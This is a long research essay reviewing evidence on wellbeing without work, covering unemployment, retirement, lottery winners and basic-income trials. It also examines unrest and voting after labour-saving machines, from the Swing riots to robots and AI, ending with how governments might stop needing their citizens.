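If unemployed people are unhappy partly because they aren't doing what others expect, they should feel better when the expectation goes away. Those who reach retirement age provide a good test, since they retire without leaving a job. Chan and colleagues describe a German study in which the life satisfaction of unemployed people rose significantly when they retired, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. In a wider European study, depression fell by 23 percent when people passed their country's early retirement age, with no significant increase in government payments or social activities.

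Neither lost structure nor low income can explain this relief, because both stayed the same. The usual interpretation is that retirement restores the respectability a man of 60 loses by being unemployed. But retirement also ends the job search, with its rejections, and makes a small income more certain, which Fryer would count as regaining some control. Both studies come from countries with fairly secure pensions, and the relief may be smaller where losing a job also means losing health insurance.

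Unemployment also seems to cause less distress where it is common. In a British study, unemployed people were less distressed if their partner, other adults in the household or many people of their own sex in the region were also out of work, even though high regional unemployment makes a new job harder to find. Others' unemployment could make people with jobs more distressed, perhaps because they feared losing their own. But the Danish increase in deaths was greater where local unemployment was high.

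Jahoda and colleagues similarly suspected that in a town where only some people were out of work, comparison with others might bring on despair at a higher income than in Marienthal.

### Which conditions would carry over

Broad automation, like these cases, could force people out of work and leave them unable to return. Most people in the closure studies could look for another job, so the studies may understate the harm when there are no jobs to find. Yet unemployed people feel better when they reach retirement, even though it is also permanent. Being expected to work but unable to may be worse than never working again. If so, telling people to retrain for jobs that no longer exist would prolong the harm.

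Automation need not make people poor, since an economy that produces far more could pay those without work more than the quarter of a wage that unemployed people received in Marienthal. Whether it would is a political question. The American and European results suggest that better support would prevent much of the harm, though the Danish deaths suggest that some would remain.

Stigma would probably depend on how unevenly the jobs disappeared. The first people to lose them would live among neighbours who still worked, as the Danish men did. The expectation to work might fade if most people stopped working, but the British regions with high unemployment can't show this, because most people in their labour force still had jobs. In Marienthal hardly anyone had a job, and most families were resigned rather than content, though they were also poor and lived in a country that still expected men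 to work.

Marienthal offers only a little evidence on whether people who never had a career would miss one, and it is discouraging. The researchers held an essay contest for young people on how they saw their future, with a pair of trousers as the prize, and received only fifteen entries. The five entrants who were apprentices described the steps they planned to take in their trades. The others hoped for socialism or world revolution and wrote nothing about their own plans.

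## People with income who do not need to work

The villagers of Marienthal lost their wages along with their work, so their experience doesn't show how people live when they have an income and don't need a job. Lottery winners, people on unconditional cash payments, retirees and citizens of the oil-rich Gulf states have come closer to that condition, but they all live in societies where somebody still has to work, which limits what their lives can show about broad automation.

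### Lottery winners

A lottery makes some people richer at random and leaves their hourly pay unchanged, so it isolates the effect of income on work. Chan and colleagues report that 85 to 89 percent of winners kept working in several American and Swedish studies, although the average prize ranged from just under $400,000 in a Swedish study to $7.2 million in an American one (in 2026 dollars). Winners were more likely to keep working if work was central to how they saw themselves or they found their jobs rewarding. Older winners were more likely to retire. Many Swedish winners used the money to take a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time, and others cut their hours.

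These figures come from voluntary questionnaires and depend heavily on the size of the prize. The American winners who kept working had won $5.2 million on average. If the two American averages cover the same people, the few who stopped had won roughly $20 million each. A forty-year-old cannot live on $400,000 until retirement age, so continuing to work after winning that much is weak evidence that people love their jobs.

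Official earnings records are a better guide. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, matched the winners of three Swedish lotteries to government registers. One lottery came with a bank account that paid prizes instead of interest, which about half of all Swedes held in the late 1980s. The economists compared players who had the same chance of a large prize, so the players differed only in luck. A prize of 1 million kronor (about $140,000, or nearly six years of a typical Swede's disposable income) cut the winner's earnings by a total of about 80,000 kronor over the next ten years, or half a year's pay. Earnings began to fall immediately, mostly because winners worked shorter hours, and the drop was similar for men and women and at every age and level of education.

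American lottery winners cut their earnings more than Swedish winners do. In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023) used tax records from 1999 to 2016 to compare people's earnings before and after they won, with later winners as a comparison group. Households earned about $2.30 less each year for every $100 won, compared with about $1 in Sweden when the winner's spouse is included. Richer American households made larger cuts, with earnings falling by $3.10 per $100 in the top quarter and $1.30 in the bottom quarter.

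Economists often express the response as the amount of pay people give up for each extra dollar of yearly income from other sources. Golosov and colleagues put it at 50 cents for Americans. Cesarini and colleagues estimate 11 cents over a Swede's whole life, and their 2017 published version gives a range from 17 cents for a 20-year-old to 4 cents for a 60-year-old. The Swedish figures are lower partly because they spread the lottery prize over years of retirement, when winners have no earnings left to cut. But Golosov and colleagues found that Europeans still responded noticeably less than Americans after they made the studies comparable, and they warn against using one country's estimate for another.

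These numbers test the tastes that fit two centuries of falling hours. The worker in the earlier example would give up about 43 cents of pay for each extra dollar of other income, or 32 cents with the alternative tastes. American winners give up slightly more than 43 cents, and Swedish winners much less. At the American rate, a worker on $20 an hour would need an extra $1,000 a week to shorten her week from 40 hours to Keynes's 15. At the rate for the youngest Swedes, she would need nearly $3,000. Both figures assume that people would keep giving up the same share of each extra dollar at incomes far larger than most prizes provide.

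Lottery winners seem to be more satisfied with their lives, though the evidence on their mental health is mixed. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health, and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) lists four studies of windfalls, of which three found higher life satisfaction and one found no change. The results for mental health range from better to possibly worse. A 2020 study by Lindqvist and others found higher satisfaction but no change in mental health. These studies give little support to the idea that sudden wealth ruins people, but they can't show how people fare without work, since most winners kept their jobs.

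### What people say they would do

People's stated views about work broadly match how lottery winners behave. Hardly any employees in Schawbel's survey wanted to stop work altogether, even if their pay stayed the same. In an American poll that Chan and colleagues cite, 67 percent said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity.

People seem to expect others to be less attached to work than they say they are themselves. Before a German trial of basic income, both the public and academic experts greatly overestimated how much less recipients would work, according to WU Vienna's *Basic Income* (2026). The poll also asked what people in general need, and respondents can judge that only from a world where most adults under 65 have jobs and those without them often feel ashamed.

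### Cash with no conditions

A universal income would pay people every month, whether or not they worked. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on one of the largest American trials of the idea. The trial covered 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, all with low or modest incomes. Two charities paid 1,000 of them, chosen at random, $1,000 a month for three years, which raised their household income by about 40 percent. The other 2,000 received $50 a month.

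The larger payment lowered employment by 4.1 percentage points and cut work by one to two hours a week. Partners cut their hours by about as much. For every dollar the charities paid, the household's other income fell by 28 cents, which is between the Swedish and American lottery estimates. People mostly responded by leaving a job or staying out of work longer. Many low-paid jobs allow little choice of hours, and 44 percent of those employed at the start wanted to work more or fewer hours. *Key Findings*, a summary by OpenResearch, which ran the research, shows that single parents cut their working week by 2.8 hours, while the effect on everyone else was not statistically significant.

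Participants kept time diaries on a phone app. Recipients spent the freed time mainly on leisure and partly on travel other than commuting. The diaries ruled out all but small increases in child care, exercise, job search and self-improvement, and recipients spent no more time with friends than the comparison group did. The changes in solitary and social leisure were too small to show which grew more. Because recipients freed only an hour or two a week, the trial is a weak test of the passive-leisure scenario, but it doesn't support the hope that people will use free time for study or training.

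The recipients' politics did not change much either. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, which uses the same trial, reports no effect on political participation or engagement. The estimates rule out an increase in voting as large as one would predict from the turnout gap between richer and poorer Americans. Brady, Verba and Schlozman's theory links political activity to money, time and civic skills. The recipients gained money but little time, and they may have gained no civic skills.

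In Germany, the charity Mein Grundeinkommen, which campaigns for a basic income, paid recipients €1,200 a month for three years from 2021. Some 140,000 private donors covered the cost, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*. About two million people applied. The researchers limited the trial to people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone on modest incomes, and compared 107 recipients with 1,580 similar people who were not paid. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for work, and Bohmann and colleagues report those for wellbeing and time use.

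| | American trial | German trial |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment, for three years | $1,000 | €1,200 |
| People paid | 1,000 | 107 |
| Average household at the start | about three people | one person |
| Change in employment | -4.1 percentage points | about zero, give or take 5 points |
| Change in weekly hours | -1.3 | -1.3 (not statistically significant) |
| Wellbeing | better in year one, then no difference | better throughout and 18 months afterwards |
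| Time with friends | no clear change | +1.3 hours a week |
| Civic activity | no change in political participation | volunteering +0.4 hours a week (not statistically significant) |

The German and American data do not conflict, although the German researchers concluded that people do not withdraw from work and the American researchers found a moderate withdrawal. The German group was so small that its margin of error includes a fall in employment as large as the American one. The two studies' best estimates of the change in hours are the same. On this evidence, a grant that raises a low income by about half for three years shortens the average working week by about an hour.

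The difference in wellbeing is real and harder to explain. German recipients' life satisfaction rose by 0.43 standard deviations, their mental health by 0.31 and their sense of purpose by 0.25. On average, about nine-tenths of the combined gain remained after the payments stopped. Bohmann and colleagues argue that a person living alone has full control of the money, whereas an American recipient usually had to share it. They add that Germany's health insurance and welfare system may have helped. Both explanations are plausible, but they proposed them after seeing the results. The gains are also self-reported, and the recipients knew they had won something that two million people wanted. Bohmann and colleagues checked whether this or disappointment in the comparison group could explain the effect and think it unlikely.

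The German recipients saved more than a third of the money and donated an average of €170 to charity every six months, compared with €73 in the comparison group. The estimated 0.4 extra hours of volunteering a week would be a large gain on a base of about one hour, but the true change could be anything from a slight fall to a rise of nearly an hour. Nearly all the recipients kept their jobs, so these results don't show how people live without work. Bohmann and colleagues think that staying employed probably supported the recipients' wellbeing.

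Advocates and critics of basic income interpret the many smaller American pilots differently. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, counts 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 randomised trials with published results on jobs, payments raised employment by an average of 0.8 percentage points. *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), from the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for such payments, concludes from more than 40 pilots that cash strengthens employment. But only four of the 30 trials paid at least 500 people, and a small trial can easily miss a change of a few points. Surveys can also mislead. In the trial that Vivalt and colleagues studied, employment fell by 2.3 points according to participants' answers but by 6.6 points according to employers' records. The small average gain should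 therefore not outweigh the detailed results of the large trial.

These payments all had an end date, which probably made people cautious about leaving a job they would need again. The American recipients looked for work more actively in the final year, and the gap in employment narrowed after the money stopped. A permanent income might reduce work more.

### Payments that continue for life

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund for decades. Bernhard and colleagues cite a study by Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, who found that the dividend had no effect on employment and raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. The payment is permanent and goes to nearly everyone, as a basic income would, but it is small. The 2019 dividend of $1,606 was worth about two weeks' pay to someone earning $20 an hour. Because nearly everyone in the state receives it at once, the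 extra spending may also create jobs that hide some withdrawal from work.

Some Native American tribes share casino profits among their members. *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* examines how this income affected voting. Parents did not vote more, whatever their income had been, but children from initially poor families voted more when they grew up. A secure income may therefore strengthen civic life by changing childhood, an effect that takes a generation to appear and that a three-year trial could not detect. This gives some support to the civic-renewal scenario, though the effect does not come from free time, and children from comfortable families might not respond in the same way.

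### Retirement by choice and by force

Retirees are the largest group of people who neither work nor are expected to. More than 90 percent of American retirees are satisfied with their lives, according to the surveys Chan and colleagues review. That figure is hard to explain if people need a job for purpose and dignity, as two-thirds of Americans say, though a completed career may supply both for the rest of a person's life.

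Wang followed Americans through retirement and found three patterns in their wellbeing. About 70 percent of people changed little. About 25 percent felt worse at first and then recovered. The remaining 5 percent improved steadily, and many of them had left stressful or unhappy jobs. Wang found no group whose wellbeing fell permanently. But the samples included only people who survived for about eight years after retiring, so those who fared worst may be missing.

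Between 20 and 30 percent of retirees say they had no real choice about retiring, because of illness, a layoff or a relative who needed care. Their wellbeing falls much as it does for unemployed people. They report worse health and mood than voluntary retirees, even after researchers allow for differences in health, income and type of job. Unhappy people may be more inclined to remember their retirement as forced, which could explain part of the gap.

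Retirement can also weaken people's thinking. Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis compared countries whose pension rules encourage people to stop work at different ages, and concluded that early retirement significantly reduces cognitive ability. Other differences between the countries could affect that comparison, but other researchers later found the same effect within the United States and Britain. Men lose more than women, perhaps because fewer of them have demanding roles at home. People's sense of purpose also falls slightly on average after retirement, though it often rises for those who leave physically hard jobs with little autonomy.

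Volunteering seems to protect older people against some of these losses. Chan and colleagues report that volunteers have better health, cognition and life satisfaction. The benefits appear at one hour a week, and more than two hours adds little. They are larger when people do varied tasks and feel appreciated. Most of this research tracks people who chose to volunteer. Healthy, sociable people are more likely to do so, which probably exaggerates the benefit.

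Free time alone would not lead most people to volunteer even one extra hour a week. Qvist's Danish estimates imply that a worker who moved to Keynes's fifteen-hour week would volunteer only about 16 minutes more a week, so someone would have to organise the rest of the hour.

Hobbies are associated with better mental health, especially when they involve physical activity. Grandparents who babysit occasionally tend to feel better, while those who raise their grandchildren often feel worse. Couples who retire together usually do well, but retiring at different times can cause friction. This fits the evidence that free time is worth more when other people have it too.

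Retirees are an imperfect model for a forty-year-old whose job has been automated. They stopped working at an age when doing so is widely accepted, many feel they earned their pensions, and they have fewer years to fill. If early retirement weakens mental ability, decades without demanding activity could do more harm than studies of people in their sixties can measure.

### Public jobs in the Gulf

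The Gulf states chose to give their citizens jobs as well as money. In 2001 most of these states employed more than 60 percent of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90 percent. Foreigners did most of the work in private firms, somewhat as machines might under broad automation.

Public employees in Arab countries report more happiness and life satisfaction than private employees. Researchers attribute this to secure jobs, higher pay and lighter workloads. These jobs are so attractive that many young people stay unemployed while they wait for one. The comparison shows that people can be content in an undemanding state job, but it can't separate the benefit of having the job from the benefit of its pay. The answers also come from authoritarian countries, where some people may hesitate to complain.

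There is better evidence from the United States that a state job can do lasting good. During the Depression, the Civilian Conservation Corps employed young men on environmental projects. Anna Aizer and colleagues found that taking part lengthened the men's lives by about a year and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6 percent, though it had no effect on wages or employment in the short run. A randomised trial in the 1990s of Job Corps, a similar programme, gave similar results. The Conservation Corps men were starting their careers shortly before demand for workers rose, so the gains may not carry over to jobs that exist only to keep people occupied.

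The 2014 oil price crash exposed the weakness of the Gulf arrangement. Governments tried to move citizens into private jobs, but many would not accept private-sector wages, and some lacked the skills employers wanted. Governments also cut subsidies on necessities. Chan and colleagues, citing work by Jim Krane, report that when the public objected, the authorities often restricted civic space and increased repression. This shows how little say people may have when a government that supports them decides to pay less, which is the danger in the dependence-and-unrest scenario. It can't prove that dependence on the state causes repression, because the Gulf monarchies limited political life long before the crash.

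### Choice, substitutes and norms

Chan and colleagues at the AI company Google DeepMind reviewed research on groups like these to ask what they imply for an automated economy. They conclude that three factors explain why some people live well without a job and others don't. The first is whether people have a choice about leaving work and some lasting control over their lives afterwards. The second is whether they have other sources of the latent benefits of work, such as time structure and status. The third is what their society expects of people without jobs and how well it supports them.

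Choice also matters outside retirement. In a study of mothers that Chan and colleagues cite, those at home who wanted a job were worse off than those who had to work for money but wanted to be at home. Lasting control matters because depending on a partner's income can leave people worse off later. When Americans divorce after 50, women's standard of living falls by 45 percent on average and men's by 21 percent, partly because many of the women had given up paid work to raise children.

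Based on these factors, Chan and colleagues recommend giving people options during the AI transition, paying them for volunteering, civic roles or guaranteed jobs, and putting support in place before layoffs begin. They expect the stigma of joblessness to persist while AI displaces only some workers. They also conclude that a universal basic income would fall well short, because it would replace the pay from work but not its other benefits.

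The review's verdict on basic income goes further than its evidence. It excluded trials of basic income, partly because most participants had jobs. The German trial found a stronger sense of purpose among people who received only cash, while the American one found no lasting gain in wellbeing. Neither trial is enough to determine how cash affects people who have stopped working, and the review has no direct evidence on that either.

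Giving people a choice about whether to work is also harder than the recommendation suggests, because they have that choice only if somebody will pay them to work. If machines do nearly everything more cheaply, the state may be the only employer willing to pay, and people would then depend on it in the way that left Gulf citizens exposed.

Chan and colleagues think the greatest limitation of their evidence is probably that it comes from societies where most people work. Lottery winners who keep their jobs have employers who still want them, and retirees' pensions depend on younger people who work. The American and German recipients were a few people among millions with jobs. These people's choices may describe the early years of automation fairly well, when most neighbours still go to work, but they can't show what people would do if nobody's work were needed.

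Studying two groups that Chan and colleagues leave to other researchers might narrow the gap. One is people who save enough to retire in their thirties or forties, who are healthier than ordinary retirees and have far more time to fill. The other is people in low-income societies where high unemployment has lasted so long that living without a formal job is ordinary. Researchers could see what people there consider a respectable way to spend a day when few expect an employer to provide one.

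## Unrest and voting after labour-saving machines

Political quarrels in Marienthal grew milder after the factory closed. But a century earlier, when threshing machines had taken winter work from English farm workers, rioters attacked 514 of the machines in the second half of 1830. The dependence-and-unrest scenario is more likely if displaced people behave like the English workers. History gives some idea of when they do, and of what has replaced riots since workers gained the vote.

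### The Luddites

British workers attacked machines long before the Luddites. Sawyers burned down a mechanical sawmill in London in 1768, and crowds rioted against textile machinery in Lancashire in 1779. From 1811 to 1813 the Luddites, textile workers who claimed to follow a mythical leader, Ned Ludd, broke machines across the Midlands and the north of England. The government sent 12,000 troops against them, a larger army than Wellington took to fight Napoleon in 1808. The machines remained in use.

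In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) link workers' hostility to machines with their pay. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46 percent, but real wages rose by only 14 percent while working hours grew by about 20 percent. On those figures, real hourly pay fell by roughly 5 percent. Economic historians still argue about the wage data, but even a more optimistic series shows real wages no higher than in the mid-eighteenth century until the 1820s. Hand-loom weavers did worst, and the power loom eventually cut their earnings to bare subsistence.

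Low pay can't fully explain the riots, because wages stagnated for decades while riots came in bursts and in particular places. A better test of whether machines were to blame is to compare places at a single moment, which is possible for the riots of 1830.

### The Captain Swing riots of 1830

Threshing separates grain from its husks. English labourers did it by hand with a flail and could earn half of their winter income this way. Threshing machines, which became cheaper and more reliable after 1810, raised output per worker about fivefold when driven by horses and tenfold when driven by water. Winter unemployment was about two percentage points higher in parishes with machines than in those without, but summer unemployment was no higher.

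The Swing riots, named after the invented "Captain Swing" whose name was signed on many threatening letters, broke out in Kent in August 1830. More than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties, including arson, looting and machine-breaking. The army put down the riots, and the courts passed 252 death sentences.

Machines were only one possible cause of the unrest. The harvest had been poor, and news of revolutions in France and Belgium had reached the villages. Landowners had enclosed common land where labourers had kept a cow or some sheep, Irish immigrants were competing for work, and poor relief was under strain.

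To isolate the effect of machines on rioting, Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, first located the threshing machines. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements that mentioned them, mostly for farms for sale or lease and makers' lists of customers, and added machines described in official farming surveys. They then matched the locations to a record of the riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 26.1 percent of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent of those without one.

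That comparison could understate the effect if farmers avoided machines where they feared trouble, or overstate it if some unrecorded feature of a parish encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an *instrument*, a factor that should influence where farmers bought machines but have no other connection with unrest. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh profitably, and it was hard to grow on Britain's heavy clay soils. Parishes entirely on clay had about half as many threshing machines as parishes with no clay, and also about half as many riots (roughly 0.2 per parish against 0.4).

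The method attributes the difference in riots between clay parishes and the others to the difference in machines. This is valid only if clay affected riots in no other way. Nobody can prove that, but it is a reasonable assumption because clay parishes resembled the others in population density, occupations, spending on the poor and distance from the first riot, and had been no calmer before 1830.

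By this method, each extra machine caused about 6.5 riots between 1830 and 1832, whereas the simple comparison, adjusted for other differences, gives fewer than 0.4. The first figure is too high to take literally, because multiplying it by the number of recorded machines gives more riots than took place. Much of the excess is probably due to the records missing most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those parishes had appeared in an advertisement. If the records caught about one machine in nine everywhere, each actual machine caused closer to 0.7 riots. Even at the low end of the statistical range, machines would account for well over half of the riots.

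Labourers who could find other work rioted less. In the half of parishes closest to the 15 main manufacturing centres, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. Caprettini and Voth think workers near the towns left for other jobs instead of protesting. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, leaving labourers with only their wages to live on. Both results come from simple comparisons that don't use the soil method, so they are only suggestive.

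Threshing was an extreme case. Farm labourers were the largest group of workers in most English counties, and the threshing machine took away their main source of winter income within about two decades. It created few good jobs, because horses, women and boys could run it. Voth told the American Economic Association that the lesson applies equally to robots, and that governments need welfare systems strong enough to let society adopt a productive machine without its victims losing too much. England's welfare system in 1830, the Poor Laws, was not strong enough to do that.

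### Industrial robots and the radical right

Industrial robots have not provoked a wave of machine-breaking, but people exposed to them seem to vote differently. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) combines voter surveys from 13 Western European countries from 1999 to 2015 with data on robots.

To measure exposure to robots, the researchers used characteristics such as age and schooling to estimate which occupations each person would probably have held in the same region before robots spread. They did not use the person's current job, because robots may already have pushed him out of an earlier one. They combined the estimates with how easily machines can do the work in those occupations and how fast the country was installing robots. A man with little schooling in a car-making region therefore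 counts as highly exposed even if he now drives a van.

People three-quarters of the way up this scale of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than people one-quarter of the way up, according to Bocconi University, where the three researchers work. Average support for such parties in the sample was only about 5 percent, so the gap is large in relative terms, though the great majority of exposed people did not vote for them. Exposed people were also less satisfied with their government and with democracy. The link remained after Anelli and colleagues accounted for hostility to immigration, traditional values and fear of losing status. The finding still depends heavily on how well they separated exposure from the personal characteristics used to calculate it, since men with little schooling may favour the radical right for other reasons.

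Frey and colleagues compared 3,108 US counties, using each area's mix of industries to estimate how much its exposure to robots grew between 2011 and 2015. The Republican share of the two-party vote rose 1.3 points more between Mitt Romney's campaign in 2012 and Donald Trump's in 2016 in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure growth than in one at the 25th. After controlling for population, jobs, Chinese imports and state, the difference was about 0.4 points. When they predicted exposure from each area's industries in 1980, to exclude recent local shocks, it was about 0.9 points.

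The paper became known for a calculation, based on the last of these estimates, in which Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania would have voted for Hillary Clinton, and she would have won the election, if robot exposure had hardly grown beforehand. But in that calculation Clinton wins Pennsylvania by only one hundredth of a percentage point, and if she loses it, Trump still wins the election. With the lower estimate of the effect, Trump keeps the state comfortably. About 78,000 votes decided the three states, so almost anything that moved a few voters could have changed the result. An effect of half a point to one point is plausible, and the claim that it decided the winner adds little.

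### Import competition as a comparison

Trade can destroy the same jobs as robots, so studying its effects helps show whether voters react to automation itself or to job losses. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8 percent in 2000 to 15.1 percent in 2010, and some American regions lost far more factory jobs to this competition than others. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, studied how politics changed in those regions between 2000 and 2016. They isolated the import growth caused by China's rising capacity to export, so that falling local demand would not distort the result.

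Harder-hit regions watched more Fox News, a right-leaning television channel, and gave more money to both left-wing and right-wing candidates. They became more likely to elect Republicans to Congress, especially conservative ones, and moved towards the Republican in presidential elections. Majority-white counties tended to replace moderate Democrats with conservative Republicans, while the much smaller number of majority-minority counties tended to replace them with liberal Democrats. The effect on the Republicans' overall share of the congressional vote was small and in some years negative. Autor and colleagues call their evidence strong but not definitive.

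The trade results resemble those for robots, which suggests that concentrated job loss matters more than its cause. Politicians also have some influence over whom voters blame. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* that populist parties mostly blamed trade and immigrants for losses that machines had caused. Trump, for example, barely mentioned technology in 2016.

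Many displaced workers have voted for right-wing parties that often oppose larger transfers, although economic theory predicts they would vote for parties that promise them more support. Welfare payments have not reliably prevented this. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, suggests that voters may be reacting partly to a loss of status and purpose, which a payment does not restore. If so, following Voth's advice about welfare would prevent less unrest than he hopes. Another possible reason, according to Autor and colleagues, is that shrinking local budgets set groups against one another over public money.

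### Fast growth without a revolt against machines

Productivity grew fastest in the decades when machines provoked the least political resistance. The table compares average annual growth. Figures for the first and last periods come from Frey and colleagues, and those for the middle period come from official productivity data and the family incomes Friedman reports.

| Period | Output per worker or hour | Ordinary pay or income |
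|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1780–1840 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| United States, 1947–1973 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| United States, 1979–2013 | 1.5% | 0.2% |

The rows measure pay in different ways, so only the large differences are meaningful. Ordinary workers' pay hardly grew in the age of the Luddites or in the decades before Trump's election, but it kept pace with productivity after the Second World War, so productivity growth alone evidently does not cause unrest.

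Postwar automation destroyed many jobs, including work done by American telephone operators, railway telegraphers and dockers. Tractors and mechanical harvesters also helped drive people from the countryside. Frey and colleagues argue that most workers could move to better-paid jobs because manufacturing was expanding and people were staying longer at school. Governments had also built much larger welfare systems than existed in 1830. Some workers negotiated compensation for accepting machines. In 1960 the American West Coast dockers' union agreed to let employers bring them in, in return for a fund of about $29 million that paid for early retirement and guaranteed earnings.

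Riots broke out in many American cities in the 1960s, and millions of French workers went on strike in 1968. A presidential commission on the American riots listed police conduct, unemployment and bad housing among the main grievances. Machines may have contributed indirectly to the riots, because mechanical cotton pickers had pushed many Black farm workers off the land and into those cities. But few people in either country targeted the machines themselves.

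Wages, new jobs, welfare and union strength all improved together after the war, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the acceptance of machines. The English parishes give separate evidence that the availability of other jobs mattered, since machines caused less unrest where there was other work nearby. Broad automation would remove that alternative, because jobs in the next town would be disappearing too. Governments would then have to use transfers to provide most of what rising wages and new jobs provided in the 1950s.

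The speed at which workers lose income also matters, separately from the rate of productivity growth. Threshing machines took a large group's main income in a short time, whereas robots and computers have mostly affected smaller groups more gradually. Office work employs a large share of people in rich countries, so AI that replaced it within a few years would be more like the threshing machine than the automation of telephone exchanges.

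### Early evidence on AI

Research on AI and voting has produced mixed results so far, partly because there has been little displacement to study. Lall (2026), in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that Western Europeans in occupations more exposed to AI are less supportive of redistribution, the left and the populist right, and more supportive of the mainstream right. Lall argues that these workers expect AI to make them more productive and better paid. If they are wrong, their politics could change quickly.

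*How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* reports nearly the opposite. Across 26 European countries, people in exposed occupations were more likely to support the radical right, apparently because they trusted politicians less and blamed migrants for their difficulties. The results may differ because the two studies measure exposure differently. This one compares job descriptions with patents. Its surveys date from about 2016 to 2022, so nearly all the answers predate ChatGPT and the findings may reflect an older kind of automation.

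In *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (2025), Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues examined votes cast since the release of ChatGPT. They used millions of job advertisements to measure how much AI had raised demand for workers in each American county. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure raised the Democratic vote by 3.4 points between 2020 and 2024. They attribute this partly to moderate voters who rewarded the governing party for a better local economy, and partly to educated workers who moved to places with AI jobs.

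This study measures how hiring affected voting, so it provides little evidence about how people vote when AI takes their jobs. A Democrat was president at the time, so the results can't distinguish voters who rewarded the party in office from voters who moved left. The effect is also relative to other counties, and the Democrats still lost the election.

Pessimism about AI is not confined to the left or the right, so politicians on either side might be able to win support by appealing to it. When Borwein and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 Americans and Canadians in November 2023, 37.5 percent expected AI to replace workers' skills, cut jobs and wages, and leave consumers with worse or more expensive products. Another 33.5 percent thought it would make workers better at their jobs, and the rest were doubtful or unsure. The pessimists were more supportive of taxing and regulating AI and of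 limiting immigration. In the United States they were more likely to have voted for Trump in 2020, and in Canada for the left-wing New Democrats in 2021. Both elections took place before ChatGPT was released, so fear of it cannot explain those votes.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the fear of job loss has political effects of its own. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026) describes two experiments, each with about 1,200 people, in Britain and the United States. Participants who read that AI would replace jobs reported less trust in democracy, and less willingness to take part in political decisions about AI, than those who read that it would create jobs. Surveys of 37,079 people in 38 European countries found a similar pattern. The experiments measured reactions to a single message, and those reactions may fade. Every participant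 read about jobs, so the experiments also can't show which message caused the difference. But such withdrawal would count against the civic-renewal scenario, and it resembles Marienthal more than the Swing riots.

Financial compensation may not ease everyone's discontent. Jacobs surveyed 8,234 working-age people in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with funding from Google DeepMind. About a quarter of workers valued their job mainly for the pay. This group supported redistribution most strongly and already had the most negative view of AI's political effects. But among people who expected AI to damage their industry, political pessimism rose most steeply in those who valued work for its purpose, companionship or status. A fifth of all workers said they would keep their job even if offered 120 percent of their salary to leave. The answers concern a hypothetical future, and pessimistic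 people may expect the worst of both AI and politics.

People publicly protested against AI in 2026. In September, campaigners rallied outside a technology conference in San Francisco, as Torrez (2026) reported in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. A Polish initiative called Democratism organised a protest to start a debate about AI, robots and jobs, according to AFP's *Robots protest rampant AI in Poland* (2026). Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called on Americans to leave work on 20 October, with partners that included a nurses' union and several youth groups. The campaign also warns on its page that AI could kill all humans, so jobs are only one of its concerns. These protests do not resemble the unrest of 1830, and with American unemployment still low, there is no reason to expect them to.

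### Whether governments need their citizens

Historians link the violence of 1830 to the Great Reform Act of 1832, which it may have helped to pass. The Act widened the vote but did not extend it to farm labourers. Machines had made the rioters' labour less valuable, but Parliament still had reason to fear their violence. Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), ask what happens when governments need neither people's labour nor their cooperation.

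One argument is that states have practical reasons to look after their citizens. A state needs them to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, and if it mistreats them it risks strikes, tax revolts and soldiers who refuse to fire. It also gains from schools and secure property, because educated people who own property produce more. If machines did the work, taxes would come from the machines' owners, and AI could run the offices and much of the policing. The government would lose little by ignoring its citizens, and the owners would have more money with which to influence it. This could happen without a coup, with parliaments and elections continuing while their decisions mattered less and less to how people lived.

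Oil is the nearest existing test, since it gives a government income without much work from the population. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. He proposed three reasons. Governments with oil can keep taxes low and spending high, so people demand less say in government. They can afford strong security forces. And oil wealth does not move people into the industrial and service jobs where they learn to organise. The Gulf states cut subsidies and restricted civic space after the 2014 price crash, which fits this account.

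Countries with oil may have been undemocratic for other reasons. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own past over a much longer period and found that growing dependence on oil did not generally make them less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that the harm appeared only from the 1970s, when governments took control of oil income from foreign companies. The dispute remains open, but neither side's evidence suggests that oil routinely destroys established democracies. Norway, for example, was a democracy before it found oil and remains one.

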